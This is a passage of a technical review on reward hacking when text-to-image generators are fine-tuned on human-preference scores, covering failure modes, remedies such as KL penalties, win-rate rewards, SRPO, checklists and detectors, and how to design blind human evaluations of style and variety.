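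| Ignored prompts | A written number instead of the right number of animals | Inspection of the images, and in other runs a fall in another score |
| Style drift | Cartoon-like animals, or a loss of the requested style | Inspection for the cartoons, and benchmark scores for requested styles |
| Lost variety | Nearly identical animal pictures | Researchers' inspection |

Saturated colour is the easiest of these to measure, because a program can calculate it from the pixels. The calculation would show how much the colours had changed, but not when people started to dislike them. Many users may like somewhat stronger colours, so higher saturation is a failure only when the picture becomes less attractive or no longer fits the prompt.

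Added decoration is harder to distinguish from improvement. A prompt for a bedroom leaves most of the furniture to the generator, and a user may like a lamp they didn't mention. The person beside the snowball is more clearly an error because that prompt described a small, specific scene.

Human labels show that HPS and the aesthetic predictor often miss malformed structure. To show that training made malformed images more common, researchers would also need people to count them in the same generator's output before and after training.

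Some of the strongest evidence is for generators ignoring prompts. The written numbers were plainly wrong, and scores on the checklist that Ban, Xie and colleagues used fell after HPSv3 training. A separate network also measured a shift towards attractive faces, even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. But TIIF and UniGenBench++ gave the opposite result, so training on a preference score does not always make a generator follow prompts less closely.

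Style drift is a failure only if the prompt specifies or clearly implies a style. The cartoon animals may have been acceptable, but the storybook illustration that drifted towards photorealism in Arena's 2026 training run was not. The UniGenBench++ results suggest that such failures extend beyond a few chosen examples, although a benchmark's style score can also be wrong.

Votes between two images are a poor way to detect lost variety. A voter may prefer the trained generator's picture of a dog every time without knowing that the generator gives almost the same picture to everyone who asks. To detect this repetition, researchers would have to show people several of the generator's images for the same prompt at once.

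## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

When Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to raise its HPSv2 score, the images collapsed into oversaturated colour around step 160, while the score kept rising. The simplest remedy would have been to stop training sooner. Other remedies change the reward itself or the rule that turns scores into model updates. Developers test most of these remedies with automated scores, which may share the errors the remedies are meant to prevent. The few human comparisons therefore deserve the most weight.

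### Changing how scores train the generator

Early stopping needs no extra computation, but developers can't tell when to stop from the score alone, because it can keep rising even as the images get worse. In practice, they save copies of the generator during training and choose one with the help of people or a different automated judge. Stopping early also means losing any real improvement that later training would have brought.

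A KL penalty acts throughout training instead. The Flow-GRPO paper reported that a well-chosen penalty could preserve image quality and still reach a similar reward, given more training steps. The penalty was less successful in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where Flow-GRPO raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3 from 21.70 to 22.82 without a penalty but only to 21.84 with one, an eighth of the gain. That paper found the penalty hard to set, because a strong one blocks learning and a weak one does not prevent hacking. Its comparison includes only one penalised result for PickScore, so a different setting might have kept more of the gain.

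#### Win rates in place of raw scores

Wang and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the way GRPO magnifies small differences. Suppose four images for one prompt have PickScores of 20.50, 20.51, 20.52 and 20.53. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 50.7% of people would choose the best over the worst. GRPO subtracts the mean (20.515) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.011), which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23 would give the same advantages, even though the formula predicts that 95% of people would then choose the best over the worst.

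Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group. The reward for each image is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of images − 1)

If the comparisons rank four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Wang and colleagues argue that this wider spread prevents the magnification. But Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so in this example the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as without win rates.

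Win rates limit the influence of one unusually high score. In the earlier group with PickScores of 20.1, 20.3, 20.5 and 21.1, using win rates would lower the best image's advantage from 1.60 to 1.34. A model that compares two images directly may also judge them more accurately than one that scores each alone.

Wang and colleagues separated these effects by converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. On the prompt-matching benchmark UniGenBench, training on the raw scores gave 63.6 and on the converted scores 64.3. Pref-GRPO, with its dedicated comparison model, reached 69.5, so most of the measured improvement came from the new model. The conversion may have helped stability more than prompt matching, because it greatly reduced the unnaturally dark look that raw UnifiedReward scores produced.

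Pref-GRPO also raised the benchmark's style score from 83.9 to 88.4, while training on HPSv2 lowered it to 75.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the images, and in a small check its answers matched the majority of five people on 90% of the style questions. This supports the grades, but the study doesn't report which generator's pictures people preferred.

In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, and the UniGenBench result fell only to 67.9. But consistent mistakes are much more dangerous than random ones, because if the comparison model always favours the glossier image, that image will have the highest win rate every time.

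GRPO-Guard, a 2025 method, fixes the clipping step instead. In flow-matching generators, the ratio of new to old probability tends to average below one and varies more at some steps than at others, so the upper limit often fails to constrain high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard rescales the ratios so that the limit works similarly at every step, and evens out the size of the updates. This prevents overconfident updates, but the generator will still learn to make glossier images if the reward favours them.

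### Changing the reward

An early method of this kind, from 2024, estimated how confident a preference model was. Kim and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, scored each image against its own prompt and against altered prompts with different meanings. In simplified form, the new reward is

exp(score with the real prompt) / sum of exp(score) over all the prompts

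If an image scores 2 with the prompt "four dogs" and 1 with "three dogs", the reward is 0.73. If stronger colours raised both scores by 0.5, the reward would stay at 0.73, so the generator would not be rewarded for them. When people compared how well images matched their prompts, they chose images from this method about twice as often as images from training on the raw scores.

#### Relative scores

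Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use a similar cancellation to steer a generator towards a chosen quality. Their method, SRPO, scores the same image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one:

reward = score with the wanted words − score with the unwanted words

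To measure realism, for example, one method subtracts the score with "CG Render" from the score with "Realistic photo". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general bias toward reddish tones, cancels out. However, a flaw that the preference model associates with photographs would still raise the reward.

SRPO also changes how the score's gradient reaches the generator. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the generator remove a small part of that noise, and removes the rest by calculation. It can therefore train the early sampling steps, which ReFL and DRaFT mostly do not train. In a test on 200 prompts, annotators marked images as oversaturated, too smooth or lacking in detail more often when training had used only the late steps.

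Shen and colleagues used SRPO to train FLUX.1-dev for realism and fine texture, with HPSv2.1 as the underlying score. Five people then rated the images for each of 500 prompts. The share rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. With ReFL, a version of DRaFT, and the reinforcement learning method DanceGRPO, the share ended between 3.1% and 4.7%. SRPO's gradient method with the ordinary score reached 3.9%, so the relative reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

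SRPO left the average HPSv2.1 score unchanged, while the other methods raised it but made the ratings slightly worse. A developer choosing by that score alone would have picked the wrong generator.

SRPO's developers ran this study, and realism was one of the qualities that the annotators graded. The other methods were not designed for realism, so the comparison favours SRPO. A more photographic generator is also a poor choice for someone who wants a storybook illustration. SRPO can be used for other styles, but the results depend on how well the preference model recognises the styles' names. It worked best for "painting", the most frequent style word in HPSv2's training prompts. For the rarer "cyberpunk" it produced grid-like flaws, and most ratings were about the same as for the original generator. HPSv2's developers had removed many style words from their prompts, which probably makes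 this problem worse.

#### A score that keeps learning

Mao and colleagues keep retraining the score while the generator learns. For their method, Adv-GRPO, they made eight reference images per prompt with Qwen-Image, another generator. Whenever the average PickScore of the images from Stable Diffusion 3 overtook that of the references, they trained part of PickScore to tell the two sets apart. The loss is

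loss = −log R(reference image) − log(1 − R(generated image))

where R is the probability that an image is a reference. If the generator has been raising its score with harsh colours that the references lack, PickScore learns to mark those colours down.

Twelve evaluators compared images from 100 prompts and preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images to ordinary Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time. Both generators had reached almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, so Adv-GRPO's advantage did not come from training less. This is better evidence than a comparison after equal numbers of training steps. But training with PickScore still left image quality below that of the original Stable Diffusion 3, even though the evaluators preferred the new images' aesthetics 72.6% of the time.

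A second version replaces PickScore with a small classifier built on DINO, a network that learned to represent images without captions or votes. Evaluators preferred this version to the original generator on aesthetics (a 72.4% win rate), match with the prompt and quality.

Some of that gain may come from copying Qwen-Image. But ordinary training on the reference images would copy it too, and evaluators preferred the DINO version to a generator trained that way by more than 70% on both aesthetics and quality. The references still determine which images are treated as good, so when Mao and colleagues supplied anime pictures, the generator's output moved towards anime. A developer who wants to preserve many styles would therefore need references in all of them.

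#### Written criteria

*AutoRubric-T2I* replaces the preference model with written rules. A vision-language model looks at 256 pairs of images that people have compared, explains each choice and proposes rules that might apply to other images. A judge then scores every image on each rule, and the reward is

reward = w₁ × P(yes to rule 1) + w₂ × P(yes to rule 2) + …

The method fits the weights w to the human choices, with a penalty that sets the weights of redundant rules to zero. It then finds pairs that the rules still rank wrongly, writes new rules for them and fits the weights again.

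With these rules, the judge Qwen3-VL-8B chose the preferred image in 62.5% of the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. When it graded one image at a time without the rules, its accuracy was 26.5%, and most of the difference comes from ties. Counting each tie as half a correct answer raises the 26.5% to 58.0%.

The rules caused much less style drift than HPSv3 when used as a training reward. Training with rules learned from HPSv3's data raised the style score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 87.6 to 90.0 on short UniGenBench++ prompts and lowered it from 91.7 to 90.7 on long ones. In the four-way human comparison described earlier, people chose images from the model trained with these rules 44.8% of the time. The reported 95% interval, 40.7% to 48.9%, is about what 600 independent choices would give, but the comparison used only 20 prompts, so the interval probably understates how much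 the result could change with different prompts.

#### Scores for individual users

A developer could also fit a score to each user's own choices. This would help where people disagree because their tastes differ, as Hönekopp found is often the case with faces. A personal score could favour flat colour for one user and rich detail for another, instead of pushing both users' images towards an average.

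Personal scores would not by themselves prevent reward hacking. A few dozen choices reveal little about a person's taste in kinds of pictures they have not compared, and a generator can exploit errors in a personal score just as it can in a shared one. To test the idea, researchers would have to train a generator on each person's score and ask that person to compare its pictures with those from a generator trained on a shared score.

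### Five million votes were not enough

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues combined a preference score with several kinds of written criteria and tested the result in Arena's live vote. They also tested whether training a preference score on a very large set of votes makes it safe to optimise alone. The Arena preference model was trained on about 5 million votes, nearly ten times as many as PickScore.

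The team trained FLUX.2-dev on this score with a very weak KL penalty for 150 rounds, saving a copy of the model every 30 rounds. For each of 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the copy's image with one from the original generator, judging each pair in both orders. The reward kept rising during training, but the overall win rate levelled off and then fell. The best copy won only 50.7% of comparisons, no better than the original. The win rate on aesthetics stayed at or above 50%, while the win rate on prompt faithfulness was below 50% and kept falling.

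With PickScore as the reward, the overall win rate was below 50% from the first saved copy onward and peaked at 46.1%. Training did more damage to Ideogram-4, a generator especially good at rendering text. After it was trained on the Arena score and a reward for correctly written text, without the other criteria, its best saved copy won 26.6% of comparisons.

These curves rise and fall like the ones Gao and colleagues found in language models, but they plot quality against training time instead of KL divergence, so they don't test the formulas. Quality is also measured by a vision-language model's choices, not human votes. The team explains the pattern by noting that a single score lets gains in looks make up for missing content. The generator can therefore keep raising its reward while leaving out more of what the prompt asked for.

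The team repeatedly trained with the preference score and written criteria together, each time using a version of the preference model that had learned from a different number of votes. Versions that had learned from more votes gave better results.

| Votes behind the preference model | Win rate against the original FLUX.2-dev (%) |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7 |
| About 100,000 | 60.7 |
| About 500,000 | 61.1 |
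| About 5.6 million | 64.2 |

The first tenfold increase added seven percentage points, and the next 56-fold increase added only 3.5. The team did not repeat the preference-only training with fewer votes, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra votes delay over-optimisation.

### How Arena combined its rewards

The first addition was the faithfulness checklist from *Arena-T2I Hard*, which averages 18 yes/no questions per prompt. The reward was the share of "yes" answers.

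Adding two rewards with different scales can leave one with little influence. The team therefore subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the two rewards with equal weights. In an earlier experiment with FLUX.1-dev, Ban, Xie and colleagues similarly normalised the rewards separately. Checklist faithfulness rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other. Because these gains are on the rewards used in training, they show that both can rise together but don't show that people liked the images more.

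#### Constraints for strict prompts

A generator can satisfy the checklist by adding things. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. After training on the preference score and checklist, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The horse made the toys easier to recognise, but the prompt had asked for toys only in the steam.

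The team therefore wrote a second set of questions about things that should be absent, such as unrequested objects or a background that the prompt had ruled out. These questions help with "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" but not with "cat in red moccasins", which leaves almost everything open. Gemini classified about 31% of the training prompts as strict, and the team applied the constraint reward only to these. Two of the researchers checked 400 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 89.5% of them.

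Applying the constraint to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%, and in one example it turned a harmless background plain white.

#### Detectors that can only cancel

The team examined 205 failures of the best generator trained with the preference score, checklist and constraint. They repeatedly found garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift from requested illustration styles to cinematic photorealism. This generator produced the storybook picture that lost Elsa Beskow's style, so the checklist had not prevented the drift.

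One reason may be that the constraint questions are used only for strict prompts. These questions include a check on a named style, but the study gives a request for Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry as an example of a neutral prompt. A similar request for Beskow's style might also have received no constraint questions, although the ordinary checklist could still include a question about the style.

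The new detectors check for these two failures. For text, the judge examines the image alone. For photorealism, it compares the image with one the original generator made for the same prompt, viewing the pair in both orders, and picks the more photorealistic one. The photorealism detector runs only when the prompt specifies a non-photographic style.

If a detector finds a failure, it cancels any positive preference reward:

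new preference reward = old preference reward − max(old preference reward, 0)

Suppose an image has a normalised preference reward of +1.5 and a checklist reward of +0.4, for a total of 1.9. If a detector finds garbled text in the image, the preference reward drops to zero and the total falls to 0.4. Another image, with a preference reward of +0.5, the same checklist reward and no detected failure, keeps its total of 0.9 and now ranks higher. A detected failure doesn't change a preference reward that is already negative, and images without failures get no bonus.

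A bonus for passing the detectors would give the generator one more thing to maximise. When the team added such a bonus instead of cancelling preference reward, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for cancellation. Cancellation still leaves some incentive to pass the detectors, because training compares images made for the same prompt, and an image gains an advantage over one that is detected just by avoiding detection.

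#### Averaging two trained generators

The final step averages the changes that training made to the weights of two generators, one trained without the detectors and one with them:

combined change = ½ × change without detectors + ½ × change with detectors

The two versions had different strengths. The one without detectors clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the one with detectors on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Averaging two copies from a single training run helped less than averaging these two versions, with a win rate of 64.4% instead of 66.0%.

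The table gives the best win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev with the Arena preference model, according to two automated judges.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Checklist only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| With constraints for strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| With detectors as well | 63.5 | 56.7 |
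| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 |

Combining the preference score with the checklist produced a large gain in both judges' comparisons. The evidence for the later steps is weaker. The constraint brought almost no benefit in GPT-5.4's comparisons, and the detectors brought no clear overall gain with either judge. The win rates also don't show how often requested illustrations still came out photorealistic after the team added the detector for that failure.

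Combining several scores is not enough by itself. The team also trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds checks for objects and text at some stages. The best resulting copy won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

### The live vote

The strongest evidence for the full method comes from Arena's public leaderboard, where visitors compared pictures without knowing which generators made them. The original FLUX.2-dev scored about 1,133. The version trained with the checklist and constraints scored 1,190, and the averaged version scored 1,202. The averaged version's gain of 69 Elo points corresponds to winning about 60% of votes against the original.

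The reported margins of error were 14 points for the original and 13 for the averaged version. If these are independent 95% margins, the averaged version gained between about 50 and 88 points over the original, which corresponds to a win rate between 57% and 62%. The 12-point difference between the two trained versions is too small to show that the detectors and averaging helped.

Ideogram-4 gained 19.5 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes. Its rating of 1,223.5 was higher than any open generator's on the leaderboard on 4 September. The team did not use the detectors or averaging for this model because they saw no clear hacking after the first stage. But training had damaged its ability to write text in images, so the team added the reward for correct text.

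These votes are much better evidence than a rise in the preference score, but they test only the full method, which people confirmed improved the pictures overall. Arena did not put the preference-only generators to a live vote, so the evidence that preference-only training failed comes from automated judges.

Those judges sometimes gave opposite answers. For Ideogram-4 trained on the Arena score, the checklist and the text reward, the win rate was 40.1% under Gemini and 57.9% under GPT-5.4, so training appeared to harm the generator under the first judge and improve it under the second. For the final FLUX.2-dev recipe, Gemini favoured the version that used the Arena score and GPT-5.4 favoured the one that used PickScore.

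The preference model was also trained on votes from the same leaderboard used to test the result, and the training prompts came from Arena users. Some of the 69 points may therefore reflect what Arena's visitors like and ask for. Two results suggest that the method isn't limited to those tastes and prompts. With PickScore, which uses no Arena votes, the final recipe won 62.6% of comparisons as judged by Gemini. On 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the version trained with the Arena score won 60.1%. Both figures come from automated judges, so a blind vote on another platform would be a better test.

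Ban, Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two generators and ran each experiment with one random seed, so another run could give a different result. They also used the same 1,000 prompts to choose the best of five saved copies and to report its win rate, which probably makes the automated figures slightly too high. Their prompt filter removed requests that depended on obscure names, so the study provides little evidence about styles that only a specialist would recognise.

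### What the remedies cost

Remedies that limit change can also limit improvement, most clearly in the KL experiment, where the penalty removed seven-eighths of the PickScore gain. Some of that gain may have come from exploiting the score, so the fall in PickScore may overstate the loss in real quality. Only a human comparison could measure how much real improvement the penalty prevented.

The amount of computation varies more between remedies. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with SRPO in ten minutes on 32 GPUs, or 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO. Pairwise rewards are slower because the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size. Pref-GRPO increased the time spent on rewards in each training step from three seconds to seven with eight images per prompt, and from five seconds to 22 with 16 images.

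Arena's checklist needs many more judgements. With 1,152 images per round and 18 questions per image, the judge may have to answer about 21,000 questions in a round and 3.1 million over 150 rounds. Grouping the questions and skipping those that fail automatically reduces the computation. The full FLUX.2-dev recipe also needs two training runs because it averages two generators.

Every new criterion also gives the generator something else to exploit. The wooden horse image passed its checklist but was a worse picture, and training on the checklist alone produced images that lost detail and left out requested scenery. A checklist makes such failures easier to understand, because a developer can see which questions the image passed, but it doesn't prevent them, because an image can pass every question and still be worse in a way the questions don't cover.

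Detectors have a similar limit because developers design each one for a failure they have already found. Arena's detectors detect garbled text and photorealism, so a generator that started giving every storybook character the same face would not trigger them. Preventing that would take another inspection of the images, another detector and probably another training run.

The photorealism detector can also miss a style that was already wrong before training, because it checks whether the trained generator's picture is more photorealistic than the original generator's. If the original generator already made its Beskow illustrations too photographic, an equally photographic picture from the trained one would pass.

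## What evidence would show that a generator's style has really improved?

A generator's style improves if it chooses a look that people like better when the prompt leaves the style open, or if it produces a requested style more faithfully. These improvements need separate tests, because training can make the default style more popular while making a requested watercolour look less like one, and an overall vote may then show only the gain.

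### Studies in which people preferred the results

Optimising a preference score can produce images that people like better. In the ImageReward study, Xu and colleagues used three scores to improve on Stable Diffusion 1.4, either by picking the best of 64 images or by training the generator with ReFL to raise the score. Annotators ranked the results against the generator's ordinary output. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new images won on prompts from real users. HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

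| Score | Best of 64 images (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2 | 52.9 |
| PickScore | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| ImageReward | 73.3 | 58.4 |

On a separate set of deliberately difficult prompts, the results with ImageReward were similar, at 74.4% and 58.7%.

Selection clearly helps, but the benefit of fine-tuning is less certain. The published win counts imply about 180 decisive comparisons between the original generator and each alternative. Even if those comparisons were independent, the 95% interval around the 58.4% win rate would be about 51% to 66%.

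The study does not show whether style improved. Its ranking guidelines put fidelity above the match with the prompt in most cases, and annotators did not rate the requested style separately, so a glossy portrait could rank above a plainer one in the style the prompt named. The annotators also followed much the same guidelines as the people whose rankings had trained ImageReward. The result therefore shows that ImageReward can find images that satisfy those guidelines.

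The same study shows how much the training method matters. Xu and colleagues also tried RAFT, which generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts and keeps the one that ImageReward scores highest. It then trains the generator on the kept images and repeats the process. RAFT's images beat the original generator's in 49.9% of comparisons after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three, so an evaluation that stopped after one round would have missed nearly all the harm. The team attributed the decline to overfitting.

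Some of the recent human evidence on Diffusion-DPO, which trains a generator directly on votes, comes from developers of competing methods. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ImageReward's) modifies Diffusion-DPO to give more weight to the regions and sampling steps where the two images in a pair differ, especially where the difference relates to words in the prompt. In a blind study, 16 raters compared SDXL images for 300 prompts and answered separate questions about preference, appeal and faithfulness. They chose ToPO's images over Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

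That result shows that people noticed the change in method, but not that ordinary Diffusion-DPO improves on the original SDXL. A general question about faithfulness also covers objects, colours and positions as well as the requested style. In a separate check, ToPO gave 26% to 40% more weight to words for a target colour, shape or texture than to comparable words. A style usually affects the whole picture, so this check doesn't show that the method handles words such as "comic" or "watercolour" equally well.

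No independent blind study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an optimised generator with its original. In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 annotators compared images from 100 prompts and 77.5% of the time preferred Qwen-Image trained with HPSv3++ to the same generator trained with HPSv3. The comparison did not include the original Qwen-Image, so both trained versions could have been worse than it.

*Z-Reward* (2026) reports a net preference from a blind evaluation on 400 prompts kept out of training, based on the labels "good", "same" and "bad". Such a figure is usually the share of wins minus the share of losses. A generator that wins 60% and loses 40% would get +20, and so would one that wins 20% and ties the rest. The second result would be a smaller but safer improvement, so readers need all three shares.

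Arena's live vote comes closest to an independent test, but Arena developed the training method and the preference model. Guo and colleagues declare no ties to the developers of the models they tested, but they relied mainly on automated judgements and did not hold a vote comparing generators before and after training.

### Why a rise in a second score is weak evidence

Developers often train a generator with one score and report that others rose too. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports "win rates" based on automated scores, not human judgements. A training method called SPIN beat the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 81% of Pick-a-Pic prompts according to PickScore and 85% according to the aesthetic predictor, but only 45% according to CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The average over five scores was 72%, which hides the possible loss in prompt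 matching.

The scores also have a lot in common, since HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that preference models built on CLIP or BLIP tend to follow CLIP's own scores slightly more closely than those built on an image generator do, and suggests that this shared origin is the reason. Raters may also have similar tastes. If most people slightly favour saturated colour, scores trained on separate votes will learn the same bias.

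A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two scores are

S₁ = Q + C + E₁

S₂ = Q + C + E₂

where Q is true quality, C is an error that both scores make, and E₁ and E₂ are errors that only one of them makes. Let all four vary independently across images, following bell curves with the same variance. If a developer selects images by S₁ and S₁ rises by 3, S₂ will rise by 2 on average, but quality will rise by only 1. If all the images are equally good, so that Q doesn't vary, S₂ will still rise by 1.5.

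In the ImageReward study, fine-tuning with HPS raised the average ImageReward score from 0.11 to 0.47, and fine-tuning with PickScore raised it to 0.46. But people preferred the HPS-trained generator's images only 52.9% of the time, which is consistent with no improvement, given about 180 comparisons. Either rise in score might still look like independent confirmation, because ImageReward has a different backbone from PickScore and learned from different raters.

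A score can also exaggerate gains when it is used both to select images and to evaluate them. When the best of 64 images was chosen using either ImageReward or PickScore, the improvement in ImageReward score was about twice as large for the images chosen with ImageReward. But people preferred the two sets to the original generator's images almost equally often, at 73.3% for ImageReward and 72.2% for PickScore.

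*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of images, uses the term "oracle reward model" for a score that both chooses the training pairs and grades the trained generator. It proposes that a reliable score should give high marks to a generator trained on pairs chosen by that score. A score that fails this check is probably a poor evaluator, but one with an easily exploited error could pass, because the generator would learn to exploit that error.

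A second score is more useful as a warning. When Hong and colleagues trained with HPS, scores for the requested objects fell, which gave developers a reason to inspect the images. General vision-language judges can help screen trained generators before people evaluate them, because their training data includes fewer of the preference votes used to train the reward model. But Hu and colleagues found that these judges are still less reliable than people.

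### Designing the comparison

A convincing test compares the trained generator with the version it started from, using the same resolution, number of sampling steps and prompt rewriting for both. The starting point can change the result a lot. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), the new method's win rate over Diffusion-DPO, as judged by PickScore, fell from 79.8% to 63.6% when Diffusion-DPO started from the same generator.

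Tests of style need particular care with prompt rewriting. In their automated evaluation, Ban and colleagues had Gemini expand each prompt before both generators used it, while the judge saw the original prompt. This treats both generators equally and may match how people use them, but the rewriter could add lighting or camera terms that push an illustration towards photography. Running part of the test without rewriting would show whether the generator or the rewriter had changed the style.

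Researchers should test the generator on new prompts, because it may have learned what works for prompts from one website. They could ask people who had no part in training to write the prompts after training ends, with separate groups for prompts that name no style, prompts that name a medium such as woodcut, and prompts that name a particular artist. The writers should also rate the results for their own prompts, because they know what they wanted. Ratings from other people can show whether the preference extends beyond the writer.

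The raters should not include anyone whose votes helped build the preference score used to train the generator. Ideally, they should also come from a different community, since new visitors to the same site may share earlier visitors' tastes. Raters should not know which generator made each image, and software should randomise which image appears on the left.

Researchers should keep raters' original answers even when they disagree. For their human evaluation, Mao and colleagues cross-checked inconsistent annotations, adjudicated some, and refined the scoring guidelines as the work went on. These steps can correct misunderstandings, but they can also make a real difference in taste look like agreement. It would be safer to settle the guidelines in a small trial, then leave them unchanged for the main test.

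#### Rating several copies from the same run

Testing only the final generator can hide both successes and failures during training. RAFT's human ratings fell over three rounds. In the HPSv2 run that Wang and colleagues described, the images collapsed while the score kept rising. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO also drifts towards oversaturated or distorted images as training continues.

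Researchers should therefore save perhaps five or six copies of the generator during training, including at least one from after the point where the developer would normally stop, and have people compare each with the original. If the win rates were 54%, 60%, 62%, 57% and 48%, researchers would see the peak at the third copy, but testing only the last copy would suggest that training had achieved nothing.

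*DiT-Reward* (2026) used a similar design with automated judges. GPT-5 and Gemini graded generators trained with two different rewards at 18 matching points in training, from step 60 to step 1,080. A study with human raters could use fewer points and add more near the apparent peak.

After choosing the best copy, researchers need fresh prompts to measure its win rate. A win rate measured from 1,000 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If five copies were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured win rate would exceed that copy's true win rate by nearly two points on average.

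Researchers should also repeat the whole training run. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* that common reinforcement learning methods make noisy updates, so features that the reward doesn't constrain, including style, can drift at random. When they inspected their own images, they judged that quality peaked around training round 200 and that the pictures later drifted towards simple cartoons. If three runs with the same reward produced three different looks, noise would be a better explanation than a preference built into the score, but if all three produced the same look, the score or the training method would be the more likely cause.

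### Asking about style and variety

People should answer separate questions about each pair of images. The annotators for *HPSv3++* had to choose the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall visual quality. This question has no clear answer when one image matches better and the other looks better. A test of style could ask instead:

- Which image has fewer visible errors?
- Which is more attractive, ignoring the prompt?
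- Which shows the requested style better?
- Which includes the requested content more accurately?
- Which would you choose overall?

Different raters should answer different questions where possible, so that one rater's overall opinion of an image doesn't affect every answer. Each question should allow a tie. The style question should appear only when the prompt asks for a style, because otherwise raters may use it to report which look they prefer.

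Even when researchers record the reasons for a generator's wins, an overall result can leave it unclear whether the generator made, say, a more faithful woodcut or just a more attractive picture. Ban and colleagues attributed 16% of the wins of their generator trained without detectors to style, which could mean either. The same generator sometimes turned requested illustrations into photorealistic scenes.

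#### Experts for named styles

Most people can tell a watercolour from a photograph, but far fewer can tell whether a drawing resembles Elsa Beskow's work. When a test covers a named artist's style, the raters should include illustrators or art historians who know that artist's work. They should see several reference pictures with different subjects, so that they compare line, colour and composition instead of looking for a copied scene.

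As a further check, experts could see a generated image without its prompt and choose which of five artists it was meant to imitate. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. If experts identified the right artist for 60% of the original generator's images but only 45% of the trained generator's, the requested styles would have become less recognisable. The five artists should work in similar media, or experts could answer correctly just by noticing that an image looks like an oil painting.

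Experts may disagree, so at least two should judge each image independently. The test should also include some real works by the artists. If experts can't match those reliably, their failure to match generated images is weak evidence against the generator. A high matching rate isn't sufficient evidence of improvement, because a crude imitation that exaggerates one famous feature could be easy to recognise but still a poor example of the style.

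#### Variety across seeds and prompts

A seed is the number that determines a generator's random starting noise. For each prompt, researchers could generate 16 images with different seeds and measure the average difference between them:

variety = sum of the differences between all pairs / number of pairs

Sixteen images form 120 pairs. An image network not trained on preference votes could measure how much the images in each pair differ, and people could check the result by comparing whole grids of images.

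Training can make a generator's images for a given prompt less varied because more of them follow the prompt. Suppose the original generator includes the requested dog in only half its images, while the trained one always includes it. The original's images will be more varied partly because more of them are mistakes. A fair comparison of variety should therefore use only images that satisfy the prompt, and the same number from each generator.

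Researchers also need to compare images across prompts. A generator could vary the pose and background every time but give watercolours, woodcuts and pencil drawings the same cinematic lighting. Researchers could measure whether images in different requested styles became more alike after training. They could also ask people to sort unlabelled images by style. If people made more mistakes with images generated after training, the generator would have lost some of its range, even if each picture looked better.

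### How many votes are enough?

Suppose people truly prefer the trained generator 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of comparisons should be about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. With p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives n = 783. A 60% win rate needs only about 190 comparisons, and a 52% win rate needs about 4,900.

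The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, which would mean a new prompt and a new rater each time. In most studies, several people vote on the same images. The rate at which they agree determines how much new information each extra vote adds. If the two generators win equally often overall and two raters agree 65% of the time, as in the ImageReward study, votes on the same pair have a correlation of 0.30. The number needed then becomes

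783 × [1 + (votes per prompt − 1) × 0.30]

With five votes per prompt, a study needs about 1,720 votes on 345 prompts. Adding voters cannot make up for having very few prompts. At this correlation, even unlimited votes on 100 prompts would give no more information than 333 independent comparisons.

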